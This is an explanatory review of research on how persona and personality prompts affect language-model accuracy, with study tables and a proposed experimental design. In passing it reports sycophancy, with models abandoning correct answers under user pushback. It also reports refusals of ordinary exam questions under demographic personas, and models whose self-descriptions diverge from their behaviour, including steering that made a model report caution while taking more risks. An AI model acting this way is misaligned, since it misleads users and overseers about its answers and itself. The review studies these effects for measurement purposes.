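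*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested twelve personas on six small models. Eight were experts, such as a mathematician or a software engineer, and the other four were a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant assistant. Each persona had versions of about 5, 75 and 150 tokens, and "You are a mathematician" is one of the shortest.

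MMLU accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts from its original training, and that longer descriptions have a stronger effect.

Personas helped with some open-ended tasks. On MT-Bench, where another model grades written replies from 1 to 10, the long expert personas raised scores for extracting information by 0.65 points and for science by 0.60. They lowered scores for coding by 0.65, humanities by 0.20 and mathematics by 0.10. Each category has only ten questions, so these differences are uncertain. The science persona supplied no new facts, and Hu and colleagues attribute its gain to a more structured reply that the grading model scored higher.

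Their results for individual models give a better idea of what causes the MMLU losses. The "average persona" column is the mean over all twelve personas, and the last column uses a persona chosen to match the subject. The two R1 models are small and were trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Default prompt | Empty system prompt | Average persona | Matched persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
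| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | – | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 71.3 | 66.9 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 64.0 | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 51.0 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 51.5 | 35.1 | 34.4 |

Matching the persona to the subject made little difference. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 2 points compared with the average persona, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by almost 3. Llama also lost 4.4 points with an empty system prompt in place of its default one, so part of its loss under a persona may come from removing the default prompt.

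Llama's 22-point drop is probably not a loss of knowledge. With the matched persona, its score fell from 77.3% to 21.8% on social science questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, but only from 74.2% to 68.0% on MMLU's "Other" subjects. Hu and colleagues used the same helpful-assistant persona for both groups of subjects, and that persona is unlikely to erase a model's knowledge of economics while leaving its knowledge of medicine nearly intact.

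They scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters, so refusals and badly formatted replies can't explain the drop. But the same method may have distorted Llama's scores in StressPrompt. If the persona made Llama favour one letter on nearly every social science question, its score would be close to chance even if it could otherwise answer the questions correctly. Having the model write out its answers would test this. Adding a 150-token text on an unrelated subject as a comparison would show whether personas lower accuracy more than other text of the same length.

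### How can many answers change while the average stays the same?

In *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, Kim, Yang and Jung (2024) had a model choose a suitable job for each question and then answer as someone with that job. They compared its answers with and without the persona on AQuA, a set of 254 algebra problems also included in AGIEval. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

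| | Right with persona | Wrong with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Right without persona | 95 (37.4%) | 35 (13.8%) |
| Wrong without persona | 40 (15.7%) | 84 (33.1%) |

The persona run fixed 40 answers and broke 35. Nearly 30% of the answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong, but accuracy rose only from 51.2% to 53.1%. With $f$ answers fixed and $k$ broken among $n$ questions, the accuracy shift and its approximate standard error are

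$$\Delta = \frac{f-k}{n} = \frac{5}{254} \approx 2.0\%, \qquad SE \approx \frac{\sqrt{f+k}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{75}}{254} \approx 3.4\%.$$

The shift is well within sampling error. A researcher would conclude from the two averages alone that the persona did almost nothing, but might conclude from the 75 changed answers alone that it had a large effect.

Neither conclusion is reliable without a second run of the plain prompt. A model that samples its words at random can give different answers to the same prompt, and other results in the paper suggest that this happened often. Without a persona, Llama 3 8B averaged 47.4% on AQuA, but it scored 60.6% when Kim and colleagues took the most common answer from five runs. Voting can't change the score if every run gives the same answers, so the runs must have disagreed on many questions. The table's persona score matches one of Llama 3 8B's published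 scores. If the table is for that model, many of the 75 changes might have occurred without a persona.

Small differences between job titles also seemed to matter. When Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the roles of math teacher, mathematician and math tutor in three separate runs on AQuA, the scores had a standard deviation of 6.1 points. With roles the model chose for itself, it was 2.1 points. Three runs are too few for a precise estimate, but a spread of 6 points between near-synonyms is larger than any average shift in PTCBench's AGIEval table.

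On other tasks, the balance between fixed and broken answers was less even. On a task about tracking who holds which object, the persona fixed 18.1% of answers and broke 12.9%. On Coin Flip, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, it fixed 4.0% and broke 18.0%, for a net loss of 14 points. In the paper's main results, however, the persona raised Coin Flip accuracy by 9 points in GPT-4 and 12 in GPT-3.5, and lowered it by half a point in Llama 3.

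With a persona, GPT-4's accuracy at joining the last letters of four words rose from 19.8% to 92.8%, the largest gain in the study. Llama 3 8B scored 86% on this task with or without a persona, so GPT-4 was surely capable of it. The persona may have led GPT-4 to write out its steps, or to give its answer in a form the researchers could extract.

Kim and colleagues propose running the model with and without a persona and having it choose the better answer. On AQuA, this method beat voting with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but with Llama 3 8B it scored 54.1%, compared with 60.6% for voting without a persona.

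### Demographic identities and refusals

Personas that name a demographic group can lower accuracy. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), by Gupta and colleagues, gave 19 personas to two versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 70B, and tested them on 24 reasoning datasets. Many of the personas named a demographic group, such as "an Asian person". Some of these personas lowered scores, partly because the models declined to answer. Scores also differed between groups when the models did answer, and simple instructions in the prompt weren't enough to remove the bias.

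A model's refusal to answer an exam question reflects its stereotypes or its training to avoid sensitive topics, and is weak evidence about its ability to reason. The Big Five results of Duan and colleagues have the same problem, because their disagreeable agents tended to resist answering.

Newer models show smaller differences on at least one task. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) gave demographic personas to models including GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3-32B and had them label hate speech. GPT-OSS-120b's best persona scored 1.5 points above its baseline for one group of human annotators and 1.0 above it for another. Qwen3-32B's best persona scored 1.1 points below its baseline for the first group and 0.3 above it for the second. This task relies more on social judgment than on exam-style reasoning.

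### Traits and jobs side by side

*PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested personality and occupation in the same experiment. It gave each model 16 personas and ran each one five times on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Here are Llama 3.3 70B's average scores, in percent.

| Group | Scores |
|---|---|
| Science experts | Mathematician 71.8, software engineer 72.4, physics professor 72.4, semiconductor specialist 71.3 |
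| Education levels | Kindergartener 70.8, high school student 72.6, undergraduate 71.7, PhD graduate 72.6 |
| Character traits | Clever 72.2, dumb and lazy 67.5, questioning 71.3, easygoing 71.8 |
| Jobs | Carpenter 72.6, teacher 71.6, lawyer 71.8, athlete 72.1 |

Fifteen of the 16 scores are within 2 points of each other, and the carpenter persona scored slightly higher than the mathematician. The exception is the "dumb and lazy" persona, whose prompt also told the model to answer without much effort. Like the careless persona that lowered GPT-4.1's score, it instructs the model to do the task badly. The other three traits changed accuracy no more than the jobs did.

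Smaller models reacted more strongly. Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.9% as "dumb and lazy", compared with about 44% under most other personas.

The kindergartener persona shows how playing a role can reduce accuracy. When asked for the distance between two points on a graph, Llama 3.1 8B replied, "My teacher only taught me numbers 1 to 10," which fit the role but was the wrong answer. After further training on worked mathematics solutions, the same model ignored the role and solved the problem.

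### Does training on checkable answers make models less sensitive?

Many reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. The reward depends only on the answer, so staying in character does not itself increase it.

Oh and colleagues measured sensitivity by dividing a model's accuracy under its worst persona by its accuracy under its best. On MATH500, the ratio was 0.97 for Qwen3-32B, which was trained with RLVR, and 0.71 for Llama 3.1 8B, which was not. But the two models also differ in size and in the rest of their training. Llama 3.3 70B, also trained without RLVR, reached 0.93.

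The ratio becomes unreliable on short tests. For Qwen3-32B it fell to 0.67 on AIME2024, a competition with 30 problems, where the personas' average scores ranged from 19.3% to 28.7%. Repeated runs with the same persona typically had a standard deviation of about 5 points, so an average of five runs has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If personas had no effect, the highest and lowest of 16 such averages would typically differ by about 8 points, and the observed difference was 9.3.

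For a better comparison, the researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same school mathematics problems using different methods. In one method, PerMix-RLVR, they put a randomly chosen persona in each training prompt. They then tested all the copies on MATH500 with personas not used in training.

| Training | Worst persona | Best persona | Spread | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.6 | 46.0 | 17.4 | 42.5 |
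| Imitating worked solutions | 30.3 | 37.2 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| RLVR | 34.0 | 49.6 | 15.6 | 46.8 |
| RLVR with varied personas | 41.0 | 48.6 | 7.6 | 47.1 |

RLVR alone raised accuracy by about 4 points but barely narrowed the gap between personas. Adding varied personas to the training prompts cut the gap by more than half, mainly by raising the worst score. On easy programming problems, though, the gap was 7.9 points before training, 8.5 after RLVR and 7.1 after RLVR with varied personas. So the controlled experiment only weakly supports the claim that RLVR alone makes models robust to personas.

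Oh and colleagues also explain mathematically why training with personas should help. Let $\mu_p$ be the model's original chance of solving a problem under persona $p$. The training rewards correct answers but penalizes the model for moving away from its original behaviour, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, so the new chance $\alpha_p$ satisfies

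$$\frac{\alpha_p}{1-\alpha_p} = e^{1/\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_p}{1-\mu_p}.$$

Suppose $e^{1/\beta} = 4$. Training then raises the model's accuracy on the problem from 50% to 80% under one persona and from 25% to 57% under another, so the weaker persona goes from half the stronger one's accuracy to 71% of it. But if the model never solves the problem under some persona, $\mu_p$ stays at zero because the training has no successful attempts to reinforce.

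A model whose accuracy doesn't change under a persona may have adopted the persona without any effect on its reasoning, or it may have largely ignored it. Oh and colleagues had another model judge which of two answers sounded more like a kindergartener. The judge chose Llama 3.1 8B's answer in 50% of comparisons and Qwen3-32B's in 33%, and the rest were ties.

### What about current reasoning models?

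Hu and colleagues tested two R1 models on MT-Bench and found that every persona raised the models' scores for reasoning, coding and science. Expert personas helped hardly more than random ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that the added text encourages the kind of reasoning these models learned in training, and that the identity it describes is largely irrelevant. On MMLU, however, the same models were less accurate with personas.

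In *Prompting Science Report 4*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested personas on difficult academic benchmarks. Expert personas did not reliably improve accuracy, and experts in the wrong field sometimes lowered it. Personas with little knowledge, such as a layperson or a toddler, often lowered it too. The models included OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, according to the reading notes *Basil et al 2025*. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that people had expected personas to help when language models first came out, "but it matters less today".

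## Does a model's self-reported personality predict how it performs?

In the studies published so far, a model's self-reported personality mostly does not predict how it performs. Big Five scores poorly predict how the same models behave in tests of risk-taking, honesty, bias and deference to users. Answers to questions about one specific behaviour predict that behaviour better, but part of the link disappears when the model answers the questions in one conversation and does the task in another. Nearly all of this evidence concerns social behaviour. Only two of the studies below measured accuracy on exam questions, and neither found a dependable link with self-report.

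A change in questionnaire answers can explain a change in exam accuracy only if the questionnaire measures something that also affects how the model answers the exam. Otherwise $b$ is zero in $\Delta = ab + c$, however large $a$ is. Yu and colleagues' claim that changes in personality influence reasoning depends on this link.

### Big Five scores and social behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared questionnaire scores with behaviour in 12 instruction-tuned models, from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models answered a Big Five questionnaire and one on self-regulation, which covers self-control and working towards goals. The behavioural tasks came from psychology experiments.

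| Task | What the model does | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some cost points | Number of cards |
| Social bias | Matches names from two social groups with good and bad attributes | Strength of the preference |
| Honesty | Answers factual questions and rates its confidence, then rates it again on review | Overconfidence, and consistency of the two ratings |
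| Sycophancy | Answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing view | How often it switches |

None of these outcomes is reasoning accuracy. The honesty task comes closest because its questions have correct answers, but it measures how well confidence matches accuracy, so a model that gets half the questions right and reports 50% confidence gets a perfect score.

Han and colleagues ran each model through every test 27 times, across different system prompts, temperatures (which control how random the output is) and repeated runs. They then checked whether trait scores and behaviour varied together, and whether the direction matched that found in people. About 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

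More links were significant than the roughly 5% expected if self-reports and behaviour were unrelated, so there does seem to be some relation. But its direction is unpredictable. Higher Agreeableness went with more sycophancy in the large models and less in the small ones, and both results were significant. Across all 12 models, higher Conscientiousness went with more overconfidence, the opposite of the human pattern.

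Larger models matched the human directions more often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched 64% of them, GPT-4o 68% and Qwen3 235B 82%, though only the Qwen result was clearly better than chance.

This test could miss a weak relation between self-report and performance, because a model's self-report doesn't vary much when only the system prompt and sampling change. Han and colleagues' second experiment avoids this problem by using personas to change the self-report much more.

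They gave the models an agreeable persona and measured sycophancy, then a self-regulated persona and measured risk-taking. They then calculated how well each score predicted whether a model had the persona. In their main result, a rise of one standard deviation in self-reported Agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the agreeable persona by about 52 ($e^{3.95}$). The same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03 ($e^{0.03}$). Across three ways of writing the personas, sycophancy predicted the agreeable persona only weakly and inconsistently, and risk-taking didn't predict the self-regulated persona in any of them.

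However, trait prompts can change social behaviour. GPT-4.1 gave up nearly all its challenged answers under Fitz and colleagues' low-Conscientiousness prompt. The prompt included the words "extremely unsure" to describe the model, which is close to an instruction to back down when challenged. A prompt may change behaviour mainly when its wording describes the behaviour being tested, regardless of its effect on the trait score.

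### Asking about the behaviour itself

Broad traits predict single actions weakly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses narrower questions. It adapts the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an action from a person's attitude to it, the social pressure they feel, their sense of control and their intention. Instead of asking whether the model is cautious, as a Big Five item might, a question asks whether it intends to flip cards carefully in a specific game.

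They tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, on the same four kinds of task. Each model did the tasks either with the questionnaire and its answers still in the conversation (the same-session condition) or in a new conversation (the separate-session condition). The table gives the average correlation within each model between answers to the narrow questions and behaviour, and the correlation between a model's behaviour in the two conditions.

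| Task | Same session | Separate sessions | Behaviour in one condition vs the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Across the first three tasks, answers to the narrow questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behavior in the same session, similar to the correlation between people's intentions and actions. The strongest Big Five correlations on those tasks were 0.06 to 0.07. Of the 88 Big Five correlations the researchers calculated, three were significant, fewer than expected by chance, and two of those had the wrong sign.

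The negative values for implicit bias mean a model made more stereotyped associations in the runs where it stated a stronger intention to avoid them. People sometimes show the same reversal. The honesty figure needs some caution because the main text pairs that task with questions about attitude, while the appendix pairs it with perceived control.

For sycophancy, the questionnaire seems to have caused the behaviour it predicted. It had two versions, one about using independent judgment and one about deferring when uncertain, and models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just answered questions about. Several models almost never gave in to the user in the same session as the questionnaire, but gave in 75 to 100% of the time in a new session. Their behaviour changed even though their self-reports stayed fairly stable between sessions (a correlation of 0.59).

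When Kocielnik and colleagues pooled the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between self-reported personality and performance across sessions. The link for Qwen3 235B, the only model that clearly beat chance in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

### What this means for exams given in a separate run

If researchers give a model the questionnaire in one run and the exam in another, the two runs share only the model's weights and whatever the prompts have in common, so the trait score can predict accuracy only through those. In a test of situational cues, the prompts would share the cue, such as the same text about divorce before both the questionnaire and the exam.

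Kocielnik and colleagues put the same character description in both sessions, using 30 characters. Self-reports became more consistent between sessions in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but the link to behaviour didn't recover. The correlation for sycophancy rose only from −0.07 to 0.09, and the one for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. None of the nine models without a positive link across sessions gained one. So a prompt can produce a stable, distinctive self-report in one run without making it predict behaviour in another.

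Giving the questionnaire and the exam in the same conversation creates a different problem. A model that has just described itself as careless may answer carelessly to stay consistent, as the models did with sycophancy. Accuracy would then follow the self-report only because the researchers had asked for a self-report. They could detect this by also giving the exam without the questionnaire.

Exam accuracy may behave more like honesty than sycophancy, since it depends heavily on knowledge stored in the weights. That would make accuracy steadier between runs but leave less variation for a trait score to predict. This is a guess, because Kocielnik and colleagues did not include a reasoning exam.

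### Are human traits the wrong vocabulary?

Perhaps Big Five scores fail to predict how models perform because the Big Five traits describe people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about language model behavior, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, and their answers formed five consistent factors. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' ordinary replies on the same five factors.

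The average correlation between self-report and the human ratings was 0.09. For guardedness, the factor with the most reliable human ratings, it was −0.14. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but with only 25 models the confidence interval included zero, and self-reported verbosity barely correlated with the number of words a model wrote (0.12). These correlations compare different models, whereas Han et al. and Kocielnik et al. compared runs of the same model. The outcome is again social behaviour, or at least style.

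Two other recent comparisons also found gaps between how models describe themselves and how they behave. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models chose descriptions of their typical behaviour on everyday tasks, and their choices only partly matched what they did most often. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) reports an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between questionnaire scores and behaviour. The largest gap, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset, where models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were in concrete scenarios. If models also overstate such traits after a divorce prompt, a jump in self-reported Neuroticism would exaggerate any change in their behaviour.

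### Moving the self-report and the behaviour separately

All of these comparisons use different prompts for the questionnaire and the task, so the difference in prompts might cause the gap. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) used activation steering to apply the same internal change during the questionnaire and the task. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two risk-taking games and two questionnaires, and compared each effect with the effect of steering in random directions.

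Some of the steering directions came from descriptions of a risk-taking person or from Big Five profiles. These clearly changed the models' self-reports in 31 of 40 tests and their risk-taking in none of 40. Directions that came from the models' own choices in the games changed risk-taking in all 16 tests but had little effect on questionnaire answers.

Directions built from instructions to take or avoid risks changed both the models' self-reports and their behaviour. But when the researchers removed superficial cues, such as a preference for larger numbers, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained. They could combine two directions so that a model reported more caution while taking more risks, or the opposite. These attempts succeeded 69 to 89% of the time across the four models.

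This makes the experiments on trait steering and exam performance harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues did not show that their neuron steering moved questionnaire scores as intended. Even if they had, the steering could have changed self-report and accuracy through unrelated parts of the network.

### Trait scores and exam accuracy

Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, compared models' personality scores with their accuracy on real exams. They made 11 variants of Llama-3-8B by training it further on different kinds of text, such as classic books for the "Literary Classicist" and programming questions and code for the "Technical Communicator". They gave the variants and the original model a Big Five questionnaire of about 1,000 items, then tested all 12 on MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro.

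On MMLU-Pro, Extraversion correlated with accuracy at 0.43 in science and mathematics and 0.48 in social science. On MMLU the correlation was only about 0.13. Wang and colleagues suggest that extraverted models write more, which leads them to reason step by step on difficult questions. They also report a correlation of −0.35 between Neuroticism and accuracy on MMLU-Pro's law questions.

With 12 models, a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, and none of these does. There are also 70 correlations to choose from, across five traits, seven subject groups and two exams.

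An alternative explanation is that the training text changed both the questionnaire answers and the exam scores. The published scores support this explanation, because the Extraversion correlations depend almost entirely on the original model's scores.

| MMLU-Pro subjects | All 12 models | Only the 11 trained variants |
|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 0.43 | −0.06 |
| Social science | 0.48 | 0.11 |

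The original model scored higher than all 11 variants on Extraversion and on accuracy in both subject groups. Further training on a narrow range of text can make a model lose some of its knowledge and can also shift its questionnaire answers, without either change causing the other. Among the trained variants alone, the relation between Extraversion and accuracy practically disappears.

The trait scores may also be mostly noise. If a model chose randomly from 1 to 5, its answers would average 3, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The variants' trait averages all lie between 2.75 and 3.46, and most of their standard deviations are between 1.1 and 1.5. If each trait has about 200 items, random answering would make the averages differ by about 0.1 between variants, which is how much the 11 Extraversion scores differ. Conscientiousness varies more, but this doesn't support the personality explanation,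 because the variant with the highest Conscientiousness score, the "Health Advisor", had the lowest science and mathematics accuracy on both exams.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own accuracy in different MMLU subjects rather than describe their personality. The 12 model configurations included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, both with and without reasoning. They calculated how well each kind of prediction matched a model's actual scores across 23 subjects.

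| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with actual accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description | 0.06 |
| Its prediction about AI systems in general, from a description | 0.10 |
| Its prediction about itself, after seeing the questions | 0.43 |
| Its prediction about AI systems in general, after seeing the questions | 0.40 |
| Other models' actual accuracy | 0.83 |

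Models mostly score low on the same subjects, so little about any one model's pattern of scores was distinctive. A model could have predicted its own scores well from how hard each subject is for models in general, but its predictions from a description alone were not even that good. Seeing the questions helped, but the predictions were hardly better when the model was asked about itself. On the four evaluations where Blandfort and Pawar could compare model sizes, including this one, the largest models did not describe themselves significantly more accurately than smaller models did.

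If a direct question about exam accuracy is this uninformative, a personality item such as "I get chores done right away" seems unlikely to predict accuracy any better. But Blandfort and Pawar compared exam subjects and didn't test different situations. A model that can't rank subjects by its own accuracy might still correctly predict a lower score after a divorce prompt.

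## How could a study show that personality is the cause?

A study would have to change a model's traits and its situation separately and find that accuracy changes with the traits. None of the experiments described so far did this with an exam. The design below uses the divorce prompt as an example, and each step rules out another explanation for a change in accuracy.

The researchers would put each of these texts before the same exam questions.

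| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain | No added text |
| Placebo | You are at home, and you are having the kitchen repainted |
| Someone else's divorce | You are at home, talking to someone who is getting divorced |
| Divorce | You are at home, and you are getting divorced |
| Trait high or low | A description of a very tidy or very untidy person |
| Trait held | The placebo or divorce text, plus text that keeps the trait score at its placebo level |

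### The same questions, answered more than once

If the questions differ between conditions, one condition may simply get an easier exam, as may have happened in PTCBench's AGIEval runs.

Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong can hide an effect. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate economics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered accuracy by about 12 points. When Akimitsu left out the problems that each model had never solved without the passage, since a score of zero can't fall, the drop was 17 points. Questions of medium difficulty are best, but the researchers should choose them using separate trial runs. Otherwise some questions will qualify by luck, and accuracy on them will shift in the next run even if the prompt stays the same.

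Models can also give different answers to the same prompt. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each with the randomness setting at zero. On some tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 5 to 15 points. GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs on only half of the college mathematics questions.

Those models are old, but newer studies find the same problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) links it to numerical precision. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9 points when the hardware or the number of questions processed together changed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between random seeds on small tests.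 For models acting as agents, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) warns that a 3-point gain in a single run may be noise.

The researchers should therefore run every condition several times, including the plain prompt. The share of answers that differ between two runs of the plain prompt shows how much change to expect from noise alone. They should also mix the conditions in random order, so that a hardware change partway through doesn't affect only one of them.

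### A placebo of the same length

Added text can lower accuracy whatever it describes. In Akimitsu's experiment, 37 of the 38 models did worse when given irrelevant passages, which had a median length of only 37 words. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference within sampling error. But Akimitsu wrote the passages to look relevant to the problem, so they were probably more distracting than news of a divorce. The experiment had no passage on an unrelated subject for comparison.

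GPT-OSS-120b, the model in PTCBench's exam test, can also lose accuracy when the added text is unrelated to the question. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added a random document or a random chat history to each question. The model's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 78.2% to 75.3% with the document and to 65.9% with the chat history. The test has about 200 questions, so the 3-point drop is within sampling error, but the 12-point drop is probably real.

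Length alone probably matters little for a cue of a few dozen words. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found large losses even when the filler was blank space, but its inputs were long. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), blank padding lowered one model's MMLU score to 36% at 4,096 tokens but had no effect at 2,048. A study can still easily rule out length as the cause by using a control prompt as long as the personality prompt.

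The placebo should also match the form of the personality prompt. If the divorce prompt tells the model to immerse itself and hints that the situation may influence its thoughts, the placebo should too. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a reminder meant to reduce a reasoning bias with a placeholder of about the same length, which mostly asked for a clear, properly formatted answer. Both changed internal features related to structure and instructions, but only the real reminder substantially increased features related to analytical reasoning. Without the placeholder, the researchers could have attributed both changes to the reminder's content.

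Deleting the personality text from a prompt doesn't make a matched placebo, because it also shortens the prompt. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) removed the personality descriptions from its simulated help-seekers as a placebo control, which cut the prompt from 6,243 characters to 1,723. Any difference in results between the two versions could come from the change in length.

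*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) has a better design. It presents the same facts briefly, over several turns of conversation, or over the same number of turns with distress added. Comparing the two longer versions isolates the effect of the emotion.

The prompt about someone else's divorce tests whether the subject affects the answers even when the model doesn't take on the situation. Zheng and colleagues similarly compared role prompts like "You are a lawyer" with ones like "You are talking to a lawyer". Accuracy was slightly higher with the second kind.

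### Several wordings of each cue

One wording of the divorce prompt might lower accuracy because of a quirk of phrasing. The best-known evidence for such effects dates from 2023, when Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only details such as capital letters, separators and spacing in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. In LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy differed by up to 76 points between equivalent formats. The median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was much smaller, at 7.5 points.

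*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each kind of change, the table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most harmful version, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing within the text | Padding around the prompt | Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
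| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Choosing the most harmful version exaggerates the drops. Romanou and colleagues also ran each condition only once, so the figures include run-to-run noise. Even so, a 2-point shift after a divorce prompt would not be unusual in any of these models.

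In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They gave seven models 12 paraphrased prompt templates. On a school science test, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 28 points when software compared the probabilities of the answer options, but half a point when another model scored the written answers. The conflict with *Brittlebench* is limited, because paraphrasing was also the mildest change there for six of the eight models.

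The researchers should write perhaps ten versions of each cue and ten of the placebo, and check that the result doesn't depend on one or two of them. They should also vary who writes the versions. Zhao and colleagues compared emotional sentences written by people with ones written by a model, and found that accuracy on medical questions was nearly the same with both.

### Both directions of each trait

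The trait prompts should set each trait high in some runs and low in others. If accuracy falls in both cases, as it did on one benchmark with neuron steering, something other than the trait must have caused at least one of the drops.

The descriptions should leave out words about ability or effort, such as "unintelligent" and "careless", because those are close to instructions for how to take the exam. For low Conscientiousness, the prompt could describe someone who has a messy desk and is always late. If a model given that prompt also makes more mistakes in algebra, the description has affected something it never mentioned. That is much better evidence of a personality effect than extra mistakes from a model whose prompt included the word "careless".

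### Counting the failures separately

A study should count refusals, unreadable replies and wrong answers separately. Otherwise a prompt that makes the model chattier can seem to make it worse at reasoning. Akimitsu planned 45,600 responses and left 198 unscored because the reply was cut off or the request failed. These cases were spread evenly across the conditions, so they couldn't have produced the 12-point drop.

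If one prompt produces more unreadable replies than the other, the researchers can calculate accuracy twice, once counting those replies as wrong and once leaving them out. Suppose 4% of replies are unreadable after the divorce prompt and 1% after the placebo. Counting them as wrong could create a gap of up to 3 points by itself. A loss of reasoning ability should lower accuracy under both methods.

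The researchers should also record the length of each response, including any reasoning before the answer. A model that stops checking its work may write less, but longer reasoning isn't always better. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer when the prompt contained distracting text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the computing setup alone can change response length by up to 9,000 tokens.

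Adjusting for length as if it were a background fact like question difficulty would be a mistake. If the cue changes the length, the adjustment would remove part of the cue's effect. Akimitsu avoided a similar error with the models' own difficulty ratings, which the irrelevant passage had also changed. A direct test would limit the model to the same amount of reasoning in every condition and check whether the shift disappears.

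### One prompt for the questionnaire and the exam

The same added text, including any hints, must come before both the questionnaire and the exam. Otherwise the researchers measure a trait under one prompt and accuracy under another. The two tests should take place in separate conversations, because a model's answers on the second test may otherwise shift to match its answers on the first.

The study also needs to measure the trait score repeatedly, with the items in different orders. Tosato and colleagues found that a model's answers varied more when the prompt gave it a schizophrenia persona than when it acted as a plain assistant. A distressing cue might also make answers vary more, so the divorce prompt may need more runs than the placebo.

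### How many questions does it take?

When a model answers the same questions in two conditions, only the answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right affect the difference in accuracy. McNemar's test, the usual test for this, compares the number of changes in each direction, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains.

Let $f$ be the share of answers that flip and $\Delta$ the accuracy shift. For each question, the change in score is −1, 0 or 1, and its variance is $f - \Delta^2$. Putting this into the general formula that Kotawala (2026) gives in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, the number of questions needed is

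$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(f - \Delta^2)}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{7.84\,f}{\Delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size.

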